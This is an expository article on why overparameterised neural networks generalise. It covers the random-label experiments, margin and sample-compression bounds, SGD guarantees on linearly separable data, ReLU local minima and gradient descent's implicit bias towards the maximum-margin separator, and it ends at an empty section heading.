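# Linear separability and compact data structure as sufficient conditions for generalisation in trained neural networks

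## What a generalisation guarantee for a trained network says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by making small corrections as it works through a set of training examples. Generalisation means low error on new examples from the same distribution. Networks often generalise well even when they have far more weights than training examples, and since about 2017 researchers have proved theorems that explain this for particular kinds of data. Some theorems assume that a flat surface separates the classes, with a gap between the surface and the nearest examples. Others assume that each class consists of a few tight, well-separated clusters, or that the data lie on low-dimensional curves or surfaces. Each of these properties is a sufficient condition for generalisation, meaning that a network trained on such data by the theorem's procedure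 will predict well on new examples.

### Networks, training and error

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten labels, including "cat", "ship" and "truck". A classifier for it takes a picture's pixel values, a list of numbers x, and returns one of the ten labels. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold to choose between two labels. The boundary between the labels is a straight line when there are two input numbers and a hyperplane when there are more.

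A feed-forward network stacks such sums in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and puts it through a fixed bent function, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without the bends the whole stack would collapse into one linear classifier. A network with k hidden units and a single output computes

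f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + v_kσ(w_k·x),

where σ is the activation and w₁·x stands for the weighted sum in the first unit. If the two labels are +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the prediction. Width is the number of units in a layer. Depth is the number of layers of weights, so a "two-layer" network has one hidden layer between input and output.

A CIFAR-10 picture cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours is a list of 2,352 numbers. A two-layer network of width 512 that takes such pictures as input has 1,209,866 weights, about 24 for each of the 50,000 training pictures. The network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels.

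Training lowers the training loss, which is the average penalty over the n training examples. One common penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the correct label. It is zero when the output f(x) has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using one random example, or a small random batch, at each step. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

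The training error is the share of the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, which researchers estimate on examples kept out of training. If the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the N test examples, the chance that its error on them differs from the test error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, the chance of a difference of two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) builds the classical theory from this bound. The bound does not apply to the training error, because the training method chose the classifier using the training examples.

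### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how far apart the two errors can be in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and again on a copy with every training label replaced by a random one. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels, but the images carried no information about them. The networks, learning rates and other training settings were unchanged. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularisation (the usual methods for reducing overfitting).

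| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

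A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs. After training on random labels, every network does no better on new pictures than guessing, which gives 10 per cent accuracy on this task.

ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes. Inception V3 fitted 95.20 per cent of its random labels, with a test accuracy of 0.11 per cent. Trained on the true labels, it reached a test accuracy of 59.80 per cent. Regularisation did little to prevent memorisation. With dropout (silencing random units during training) and weight decay (a pull towards small weights), the network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. The small AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

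Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted the training sets perfectly, but the test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, up to the 90 per cent expected from guessing. A network can evidently learn the signal that remains and memorise the rest. The networks also fitted the training set when random pixels replaced the pictures, and they began to fit it sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. The team suggests this may be because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

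Zhang and colleagues give a simple proof that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct examples with d input numbers each. They choose a direction along which no two examples coincide and order the examples along it. Each example gets its own hidden unit, which outputs zero for every earlier example and a positive number from that example onwards. They then set the output weights in the same order, choosing each one so that the network gives the correct label for that unit's example. This doesn't change the network's output for earlier examples, because the unit outputs zero for them. For CIFAR-10 this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the networks in the table have. The experiments showed, surprisingly, that SGD with its ordinary settings also finds weights that fit arbitrary labels.

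A memorising network's predictions on new pictures depend on its random starting weights. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting points on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, each network grew more confident as training went on, but their predictions drifted further apart. With the true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and new pictures. This is evidence against the idea that a memorising network gives a new picture the label of the nearest training picture under some fixed measure of distance, since all 20 would then have given the same answers.

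### Why the data must enter the guarantee

Any true theorem that guarantees a low test error, or a small gap between training and test error, needs a premise that the original CIFAR-10 labels could meet and the random ones could not. Without such a premise, a theorem might state that this network, trained by SGD on 50,000 examples, has a test error below 20 per cent. That theorem would be false, because the random-label run satisfies its premises and has a test error of 90 per cent. A weaker theorem stating only that the gap is small would also be false, because the gap in that run is also 90 points.

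The standard complexity measures in 2016 did not take such a premise into account. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Both are so large for these networks that the resulting bounds are useless. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's output can change when one example is replaced, does not depend on the labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical guarantees are worst-case statements over all distributions. A rich class of functions cannot have such a guarantee, but it may still work well on a restricted set of distributions that suit it.

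The data can also come in after training. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that nobody needed to rethink generalisation, because bounds that are decades old already separate real labels from random ones. One of them is

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here h is the trained classifier and P(h) is a score that the analyst assigned to it before seeing the data, under the rule that the scores of all classifiers add up to at most 1. Classifiers with a short description can get high scores. Now take n random labels out of ten. There are 10ⁿ equally likely labellings, no advance scoring can favour the right one, and a classifier that fits them all will almost certainly have a score of about 10⁻ⁿ or less. The square root then comes to roughly √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, and an error rate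 below 107 per cent is no news. For real labels Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, at 95 per cent confidence.

This bound is a good answer to the objection that theory cannot distinguish learning from memorising. But it can be computed only after training, and it does not explain why training produced a network with a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that such bounds are tight only when the classifiers that fit the data compress well, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

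### The form of a conditional guarantee

The theorems on separable and compactly structured data put the assumption first. They share one form:

*If the distribution of the data satisfies condition C, and training method A runs on n independent examples from it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained network has test error at most ε.*

The allowance δ is needed because a random training set can be unrepresentative, and often also because the starting weights are random. The error level ε shrinks as n grows. The sample complexity is how large n must be to reach a given ε.

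An early instance is due to Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. Their condition C is that inputs have length at most 1 and that some fixed vector w* gives y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example, so that a hyperplane separates the two classes with a margin. Method A is SGD on the hinge loss of a two-layer network with the leaky ReLU activation, max(αz, z) with α between 0 and 1. It adjusts only the first layer, from suitably small starting weights. Once n is large enough, the test error is at most of the order of

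(‖w*‖² / n) · log(n/δ),

times a factor that depends on α and the learning rate. Here ‖w*‖ is the length of w*, which is small when the margin is wide. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the bound. The number of hidden units appears nowhere in it, so the same guarantee covers a network of ten units and one of ten million.

A sufficient condition need not be necessary. Divisibility by four is sufficient for a number to be even, but six is even too. Likewise, data that violate C may still be easy to learn, by another route or for a reason nobody has yet proved. The theorem also does not establish whether any actual data set satisfies C, so somebody has to check that separately. Finally, ε is an upper bound on the error and is often high, so the real error may be far lower.

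*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee that does not rely on gradient descent. Its C is that some small ReLU network, of width w and depth d, closely reproduces the true labels. Its A picks weights uniformly at random from all the bounded settings with which a large network, of width W and depth D, fits the training data. This A cannot be run in practice, but its error is at most of the order of wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds because the large network can reproduce the small one in very many ways, and settings that generalise make up most of the volume of bounded settings that fit the data. Generalisation can therefore arise without a bias of SGD towards good solutions.

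### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Why does deep learning work?" can mean at least three things. One is why training reaches zero loss. A network's loss is not a simple bowl, so small downhill steps could in principle get stuck. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjecture that having many more weights than examples makes zero loss easy to reach. Whatever makes it easy cannot also explain why networks generalise, as Zhang and colleagues observed, because training reaches zero loss on random labels too. Random labels require only modestly more training. According to Attri and Guth's fitted curves for very large training sets, a network needs about 10 passes over the data to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on true labels and about 35 on random ones.

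Another question is why a network that fits its training data exactly does not overfit. Conditional guarantees address this question, and some also establish that training reaches zero loss. Brutzkus and colleagues prove this for SGD, whereas Madhow and Wang assume a perfect fit.

The remaining question is why a deep network does better than a simpler learner, and for that one needs a simpler learner to compare it with. The usual choice is a kernel method, a linear learner applied to features that are fixed before training. Suppose the points −2 and 2 on a line belong to one class and the point 0 to the other. No single threshold separates them. Give each point x the additional feature x², and the rule "x² greater than 1" does. The method never has to write the features out, because it needs only a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for the similarity of two inputs that equals the product of their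 feature lists. Its prediction is

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + α_nk(x_n, x),

a sum over the training examples in which similar ones count for more. Fitting the labels exactly means solving n linear equations for the n numbers α. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) extends the description to networks, but with a similarity measure that depends on the path the weights took in training. That is not a kernel method in the sense used here. The tangent kernel, which comes from the network at its starting weights, is one.

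Kernel methods also fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. Zhang and colleagues solved the kernel equations for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent with no regularisation. On CIFAR-10, a kernel on the raw pixels had an error of 46 per cent, slightly better than the plain networks in the table. When they first passed the images through a convolutional layer with random, untrained filters, the error fell to 17 per cent, compared with 14.25 per cent for the trained Inception network and 23.93 per cent for AlexNet. Wilson reports that a Gaussian process, a probabilistic kernel method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly corrupted labels, with zero training error and a test error that rises gradually as more labels are altered.

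An account of harmless overfitting that applies equally to kernel methods cannot explain why deep networks outperform them. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that none of the results they review supports any benefit of depth, either for training or for generalisation. Brutzkus and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a plain linear classifier already handles the data their theorem covers, with good guarantees of its own. They wanted to learn whether a large network would overfit on that data.

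## Linear separability with a margin

Brutzkus and colleagues require that y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example that the distribution can produce. This condition puts the two classes on opposite sides of the hyperplane w*·x = 0 and keeps every example at least 1/‖w*‖ away from it, because the distance from x to the hyperplane is |w*·x| / ‖w*‖. The distance 1/‖w*‖ is the margin. If w* has length 10, the margin is 0.1.

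The requirement that inputs have length at most 1 fixes the scale. Without it, multiplying every input by 1,000 would widen the margin a thousandfold, but the problem would be just as hard. The hyperplane passes through the origin, but this is a minor restriction, because adding a constant coordinate to every input allows for a threshold.

### Separable samples and separable distributions

The assumption concerns the distribution, and it is much stronger than the statement that some hyperplane separates the training sample. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a sample a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Take n points with d coordinates each, placed so that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent. If n is at most d, a hyperplane separates every one of the 2ⁿ labellings. For larger samples, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*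 gives the separable share as approximately

½[1 + erf(d√(2/n) − √(n/2))],

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The share is one half when n = 2d, and in high dimensions it drops sharply around that point. The cropped CIFAR-10 pictures have 2,352 coordinates. For 4,500 points in that many dimensions, a hyperplane separates about 99.9 per cent of all labellings. For 5,000 points it separates about one in 70,000.

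So if 2,000 such pictures are labelled by coin toss, a linear classifier can almost certainly fit the labels perfectly, yet it will be right only half the time on new pictures. Separability of a sample is therefore weak evidence of generalisation when the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples.

A margin adds information only if it is wide enough. If n inputs have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another, then for any choice of labels yᵢ = ±1, the vector w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_nx_n has length √n and satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 for every example. Any labelling of these points therefore has a margin of 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 examples. A margin is evidence of a real pattern when it is clearly wider than this, which means ‖w*‖² is clearly smaller than n. The ratio ‖w*‖²/n appears in all the bounds below.

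### The perceptron's mistake bound

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, is an early method for finding a separating hyperplane. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time, adding y·x to w whenever the sign of w·x differs from the label y. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the number of mistakes is at most r²/ρ², where r is the length of the longest input and ρ is the margin. If the inputs have length at most 1, the number of mistakes is at most ‖w*‖².

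The proof, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give in a few lines, follows two quantities through the mistakes. One is the overlap w·w*. Each mistake adds y(x·w*) to it, which is at least 1, so after M mistakes the overlap is at least M. The other is the squared length of w. A mistake changes it by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the perceptron had the sign wrong, and the second is at most 1. After M mistakes the length of w is therefore at most √M. An overlap can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

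M ≤ w·w* ≤ ‖w‖‖w*‖ ≤ √M ‖w*‖,

and hence M ≤ ‖w*‖². With a margin of 0.1 the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or ten million, and however many times it goes through the data.

### From few mistakes to low test error

A mistake bound concerns the training examples. Sample compression, a technique Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986, turns that bound into a guarantee about new examples. Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson applied the technique to the perceptron in *From Margin To Sparsity*.

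Suppose the perceptron cycles through n examples until it classifies them all correctly, and that it made mistakes on only c of them. The final w is a sum of those c examples, and running the perceptron on them alone, in the same order, would have produced the same w. The other n − c examples had no influence on the result, so they can serve as a test set, and the classifier gets all of them right. For c examples chosen in advance, a classifier with test error above ε would pass such a test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−c). The perceptron did not choose them in advance, so the bound has to allow for every possible choice. The probability that any choice of c examples gives a bad classifier that passes is at most

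(number of ways to choose c examples from n) × (1 − ε)^(n−c).

The number of choices is at most n^c, while the second factor shrinks exponentially in n. Solving for ε gives a test error of order c·log(n)/n.

This bound can be small in practice. Graepel and colleagues computed it for published results on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with one kernel perceptron for each of the ten digits. The classifier for the digit 0 depended on 740 of these images. The bound on its error was 6.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and its measured error was 0.2 per cent. Across all ten digits, the bounds ranged from 6.0 to 14.6 per cent and the measured errors from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent.

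The hyperplane the perceptron finds may pass very close to some training examples. The proof requires only that some hyperplane with a wide margin exists, since its existence limits the number of mistakes. The argument for neural networks also does not require SGD to find a wide margin, and whether gradient descent tends to do so is a separate question.

Later work settled how good such bounds can be. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, removed the factor log n. They proved that the perceptron's test error is at most of the order of

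1/(γ²n) + log(1/δ)/n,

where γ is the widest margin available on the training sample and the inputs have length at most 1. The same bound holds for the support vector machine, which picks the hyperplane with the widest margin. Apart from constants, no method can have a better guarantee of this kind. The bound needs no assumption about the distribution, only a separable sample, so it also limits the margin that meaningless labels can have. Coin-toss labels force a test error of one half, and their margin is therefore almost always at most of the order of 1/√n, the value in the example with perpendicular inputs.

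*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) gives an error bound for every hyperplane with margin γ on the training data, regardless of how it was found. When every training point meets the margin, the bound is of the order of log(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + log(e/δ)/n, and an earlier lower bound shows that the log(eγ²n) factor cannot be removed. Some hyperplanes with a good margin on the sample therefore generalise slightly worse than those that the perceptron and the support vector machine find, so even for linear classifiers the best guarantee depends on the training method as well as on the fit.

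### The same argument for a two-layer network

Brutzkus and colleagues extended this two-step argument to a network with 2k leaky ReLU units. Half the units have output weight +v and half have −v, and these weights stay fixed while SGD trains the first layer. The network can still reproduce any network of k units with arbitrary output weights, because scaling a unit's incoming weights has the same effect as scaling its output weight.

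The hinge loss is zero once y·f(x) reaches 1, so SGD changes the weights only when it draws an example with y·f(x) < 1. The proof counts these updates. W is the list of all first-layer weights, and W* is the same list with each positive unit's weights replaced by w* and each negative unit's by −w*. An update on (x, y) adds ηv·s·y·x to each positive unit's weights and subtracts the same expression from each negative unit's, where s is the slope of that unit's activation, either 1 or α.

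Each update increases the overlap between W and W* by at least 2kηvα. Each of the 2k units contributes ηv·s·y(w*·x), which is at least ηvα because the slope s is at least α and y(w*·x) is at least 1.

The length of W grows more slowly. An update changes the squared length by 2η·y·f(x) plus a term no larger than 2kη²v². Since y·f(x) was below 1, the total increase is less than 2η + 2kη²v². After t updates the length is therefore at most of the order of √t, while the overlap is at least of the order of t. If the weights start at zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

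2kηvα·t ≤ √(2k)‖w*‖ · √(t(2η + 2kη²v²)),

which rearranges to

t ≤ (‖w*‖²/α²) · (1 + 1/(kηv²)).

Brutzkus and colleagues set v = 1/√(2k), a scaling similar to those in common use. Then kv² is one half, and the bound on the number of updates becomes

M = (‖w*‖²/α²) · (1 + 2/η).

A wider network gains more overlap at each update, but the length of W* grows in the same proportion, so the width cancels out of the bound. Small random starting weights add further terms to the bound, but under the paper's scaling these do not grow with the width either.

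The count also implies that SGD reaches zero loss on the whole training set after at most M updates, because with the leaky ReLU it cannot get stuck while any example has positive loss. Moving W in the direction of W* increases y·f(x) for every example at once, at a rate of at least 2kvα, so the gradient at such a point is never zero.

M cannot be much smaller in general. Brutzkus and colleagues give a sequence of perpendicular inputs on which SGD makes at least on the order of ‖w*‖/η + ‖w*‖² updates. Part of the reason is that the sequence contains ‖w*‖² different inputs, and SGD has to update on each at least once.

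The compression step needs one change. With fixed starting weights, the trained network depends only on the examples that caused updates, but SGD may use an example more than once and in any order, so the proof counts sequences of examples instead of sets. If n is at least 2M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test error is at most

8M·log(n/δ)/n.

The starting weights may be random, provided that they do not depend on the data.

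### The bound in numbers

Suppose the margin is 0.1, so that ‖w*‖ = 10, and let α = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. As the learning rate grows without limit, M falls to 100/0.25 = 400. The table also lists M for the perceptron, which is 100, and for the same network with a learning rate of 0.1, which is 8,400. All three columns use the formula above.

| Training examples | Perceptron (M = 100) | Network, large-step limit (M = 400) | Network, η = 0.1 (M = 8,400) |
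|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | 51.6% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 5.9% | no guarantee |
| 10,000,000 | 0.17% | 0.66% | 13.9% |

"No guarantee" means that the formula gives more than 100 per cent. For 3,000 examples and M = 400 it gives about 1,345 per cent. For 100,000 examples it still gives more than 50 per cent, the error rate expected from tossing a coin.

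Part of this weakness is due to the factor 8, which comes from a general theorem that also covers classifiers with training errors. When the training error is zero, counting the sequences directly gives a bound of about (M·log n + log(2/δ))/(n − M). For a million examples and M = 400, this bound is 0.55 per cent instead of 5.9 per cent, but for 3,000 examples it is still above 100 per cent.

The learning rate η matters more. The bound is best when η is very large, but training with a very large η often fails in practice. Brutzkus and colleagues point out that their analysis covers the worst possible order of examples, so it should not be used to choose η.

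Even in the large-step limit, the network's bound is worse than the perceptron's by a factor of 1/α², which is 4 here and would be 10,000 with α = 0.01. When α equals 1, the activation is a straight line, so the network is a linear classifier and the two bounds are equal.

### Width, MNIST and the solutions SGD avoids

Brutzkus and colleagues also tested the setting on 4,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, a linearly separable set with 784 pixels per image. They used 3,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, and trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, with 40 runs for each width. At all three widths, SGD reached zero training loss and the networks did well on the test images, although the widest network has 784,000 first-layer weights.

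This supports the claim that width does no harm, but the theorem does not explain the low error. With 3,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a value below 100 per cent only if M is under 30. That would require a margin above 0.18 even in the most favourable case, when α is close to 1 and the steps are very large.

Brutzkus and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, for almost any n inputs and any labels, some choice of weights fits the labels exactly if k is at least 2⌈n/(2d − 2)⌉. For all 4,000 pictures of 784 pixels each, with correct labels on the training pictures and wrong labels on the test pictures, k = 6 is enough, which means 12 hidden units. So unless these pictures are one of the exceptions, the networks with 100 and 1,000 hidden units have weights that give zero training loss but misclassify every test picture. Such weights are a global minimum of the training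 loss, as are the weights that SGD found.

The loss function therefore cannot single out the good solution. In this setting, SGD reaches a good solution because it starts from weights that carry no information about the data and makes few updates. A network that classifies the training set correctly but the test set incorrectly would have to encode the wrong labels in its weights, and it cannot learn those labels from a few hundred updates on correctly labelled examples.

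### ReLU units and bad local minima

The proof uses the slope α at every step, and for the ordinary ReLU this slope is zero. A unit whose weighted sum is negative for some example gets no gradient from that example. If the weighted sum is negative for every unit, SGD can't learn from the example.

Brutzkus and colleagues show that this creates bad local minima for every finite separable data set. Their construction uses a direction u for which u·x is negative on at least half of the examples and zero on none. If u·x is negative on fewer than half, −u can be used instead. Every positive unit has weights cu + w* and every negative unit has weights cu − w*, with c large. On examples where u·x is positive, all the units are on, the cu parts cancel, and the output is a multiple of w*·x that has the right sign and is large enough for zero loss. On the others, all the units are off, so the output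 is 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. Small changes to the weights do not switch any unit on for these examples, so SGD stays there, with an average loss of at least one half.

Whether SGD reaches such a point depends on where it starts, and a wider network makes this less likely. Suppose the training inputs are d perpendicular vectors, each with a single coordinate equal to 1, and all have the label +1. For a given input, each of the k positive units starts in the off state with probability one half, so all of them are off with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Since the inputs are perpendicular, updates on other inputs never switch these units on, and the network never learns this input. By the theorem, with d = 1,000, SGD fails with probability at least 99 per cent if k is 7 or less, and succeeds with probability at least 99 per cent if k is 18 or more. The required width grows only with the logarithm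 of d. The leaky ReLU result does not show this benefit of extra units.

Wang, Giannakis and Chen (2018), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, changed the training method instead. Their version of SGD adds random noise to a unit's weighted sum before determining whether the unit is on, but only if the unit's output weight has the same sign as the label. The noise can switch a dead unit on for the update, which then always moves the unit's weights in a helpful direction. With this change, SGD reaches zero training loss on any separable data set, at any width and from any starting weights.

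The bound on the number of updates now grows with the width k, and by the compression argument the network needs on the order of k²‖w*‖² examples in the worst case. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a basic difference between the two activations. However, their lower bound on the number of updates is no higher than the one for the leaky ReLU, so the dependence on width may be an artefact of the proof.

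Bounding the number of updates can work even when the data are not linearly separable in input space. The parity of d numbers, each +1 or −1, is their product, and for d ≥ 2 no hyperplane separates the inputs with product +1 from those with product −1. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies a ReLU network whose hidden weights start close to random signs and whose width is at least of order d⁴. With high probability, the hidden layer's outputs for the two classes are linearly separable before training begins. SGD with the hinge loss and a small learning rate makes at most on the order of d³ updates on any sequence of examples.

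### Cross-entropy loss and deeper networks

The hinge loss is convenient because it reaches exactly zero. Most classifiers are instead trained with cross-entropy, which is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) for two classes. This loss is always positive, so every step is an update and the number of updates has no limit. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, handled this by counting passes through the data in which some example still has a loss of at least ε. They proved that SGD reaches an average loss below ε within O(n⁴/ε²) updates, for a leaky ReLU network of any width and starting weights of any size.

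That answers the training question for this loss, but it gives no compression bound, because n⁴/ε² updates can involve every training example. Sarussi and colleagues studied the shape of the decision boundary. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on separable points in the plane. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the positive units ended up with nearly the same direction as each other, so did the negative units, and the boundary was almost a straight line. With a standard deviation of 30, the directions did not cluster and the boundary was curved. They proved that tight clusters imply a nearly linear boundary for the leaky ReLU. The guarantees for linear classifiers apply when the boundary is linear, but the experiment with large starting weights shows that separable data alone does not ensure a linear boundary.

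Snyder and Vishwanath (2018), in *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning*, rebuilt the compression argument for deeper networks. They rewrote the network's output as a sum over paths, each running from one input number through one unit per layer, and made the extra assumption that the trained weights give the widest possible margin in terms of these paths. Under this assumption, a subset of the training examples, which they call network support vectors, determines the network up to a finite number of choices.

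They estimated the size of this subset on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. With the true labels, about 15 per cent of the training examples were support vectors, and the share fell towards 10 per cent as the training set grew. With random labels, the share was about 60 per cent. They attribute this to the network still learning the natural grouping of the digits, or its reverse, which takes about a tenth of the examples, and then storing as exceptions the half whose labels don't fit it.

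The quantity therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as a useful measure should, but the resulting guarantee is weak. It requires on the order of *us*/*ε* examples, where *u* is the number of units, *s* the number of support vectors and *ε* the target error. If 15 per cent of the examples are support vectors, the error bound, ignoring constants, exceeds 100 per cent for any network with more than about seven units.

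## Which separating function gradient descent chooses

If a hyperplane separates two classes with a margin, infinitely many others also separate them, because tilting it slightly leaves every example on the same side. Training with the hinge loss stops at the first separator that brings the loss to zero, whereas training with cross-entropy never stops, and the weights may approach one particular separator. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

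### The maximum-margin limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the limit for linear classifiers. Their theorem assumes linearly separable data, a sufficiently small constant step size, and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail. Cross-entropy qualifies, because log(1 + e^(−u)) is close to e^(−u) when u is large. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

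w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every training example, which gives it the widest margin, 1/‖ŵ‖. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The weights therefore grow without limit while their direction converges to that of ŵ, the separator a support vector machine would pick, even though the loss function has no margin term.

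The proof first shows that the weights must diverge. As with the leaky ReLU network, moving the weights in the direction of a separator w* lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, which requires y(w·x) to go to infinity for every example.

The next step is to see which examples still matter late in training. For the loss e^(−u), the update is proportional to

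e^(−y₁(w·x₁)) y₁x₁ + … + e^(−y_n(w·x_n)) y_nx_n.

Suppose the direction of w settles, and that y(w·x) grows like log t for the nearest examples and like 2 log t for another one. The nearest examples then have weight 1/t in this sum and the other has weight 1/t², so soon only the nearest examples, the support vectors, contribute significantly. The starting weights also become negligible, so the limiting direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. For a linear classifier, this property identifies the maximum-margin separator.

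The factor log t appears because it makes the two sides of the update match. If w is ŵ log t, each support vector has weight 1/t, so the step is of order 1/t, and ŵ log t also changes by about ŵ/t per step. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost every data set the mismatches add up to a finite amount. The training loss then falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the widest one shrinks only like 1/log t.

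The bound of order 1/(γ²n) for the support vector machine therefore applies to the limit of plain gradient descent. Adding a constant coordinate to the inputs extends the theorem to classifiers with a threshold, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², where b is the threshold weight, and may differ from the usual maximum-margin separator.

### Four points in the plane

Let the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) have the label +1, and let (−1, 0) and (0, −2) have the label −1. The total exponential loss of a linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) is

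2e^(−w₁) + 2e^(−2w₂).

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two weights evolve separately. Starting from zero, they are

w₁ = log(1 + 2t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 8t).

The conditions on ŵ are w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, ½) and the widest margin is 0.894. For large t the solution is close to (1, ½) log t + (0.69, 1.04), which has the form the theorem predicts. The table gives the angle between the weights and the first axis.

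| Time t | Weights | Angle | Margin | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | near (0, 0) | 63.4° | 0.447 | 4 |
| 1 | (1.10, 1.10) | 45.0° | 0.707 | 0.89 |
| 10 | (3.04, 2.20) | 35.8° | 0.811 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | (7.60, 4.49) | 30.6° | 0.861 | 0.00125 |
| 1,000,000 | (14.51, 7.95) | 28.7° | 0.877 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | (28.32, 14.86) | 27.7° | 0.886 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| limit | infinite | 26.6° | 0.894 | 0 |

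At first the weights point along (1, 2), the direction of the average of y·x over the examples. The points (0, 2) and (0, −2) contribute more to the gradient because they are further from the origin. Their loss therefore drops sooner, and the nearer pair then contributes more. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, but the angle between the weights and their limiting direction only shrinks from 4.0 to 2.1 degrees. Halving it again takes until about t = 10¹².

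The late turn can still change predictions. The classifier assigns a new point at (1, −1.8) to the negative class until t is about 130,000, and to the positive class after that. By then the training loss is about 0.00001. All four training points are classified correctly from the start.

### Loss, margin and test error over time

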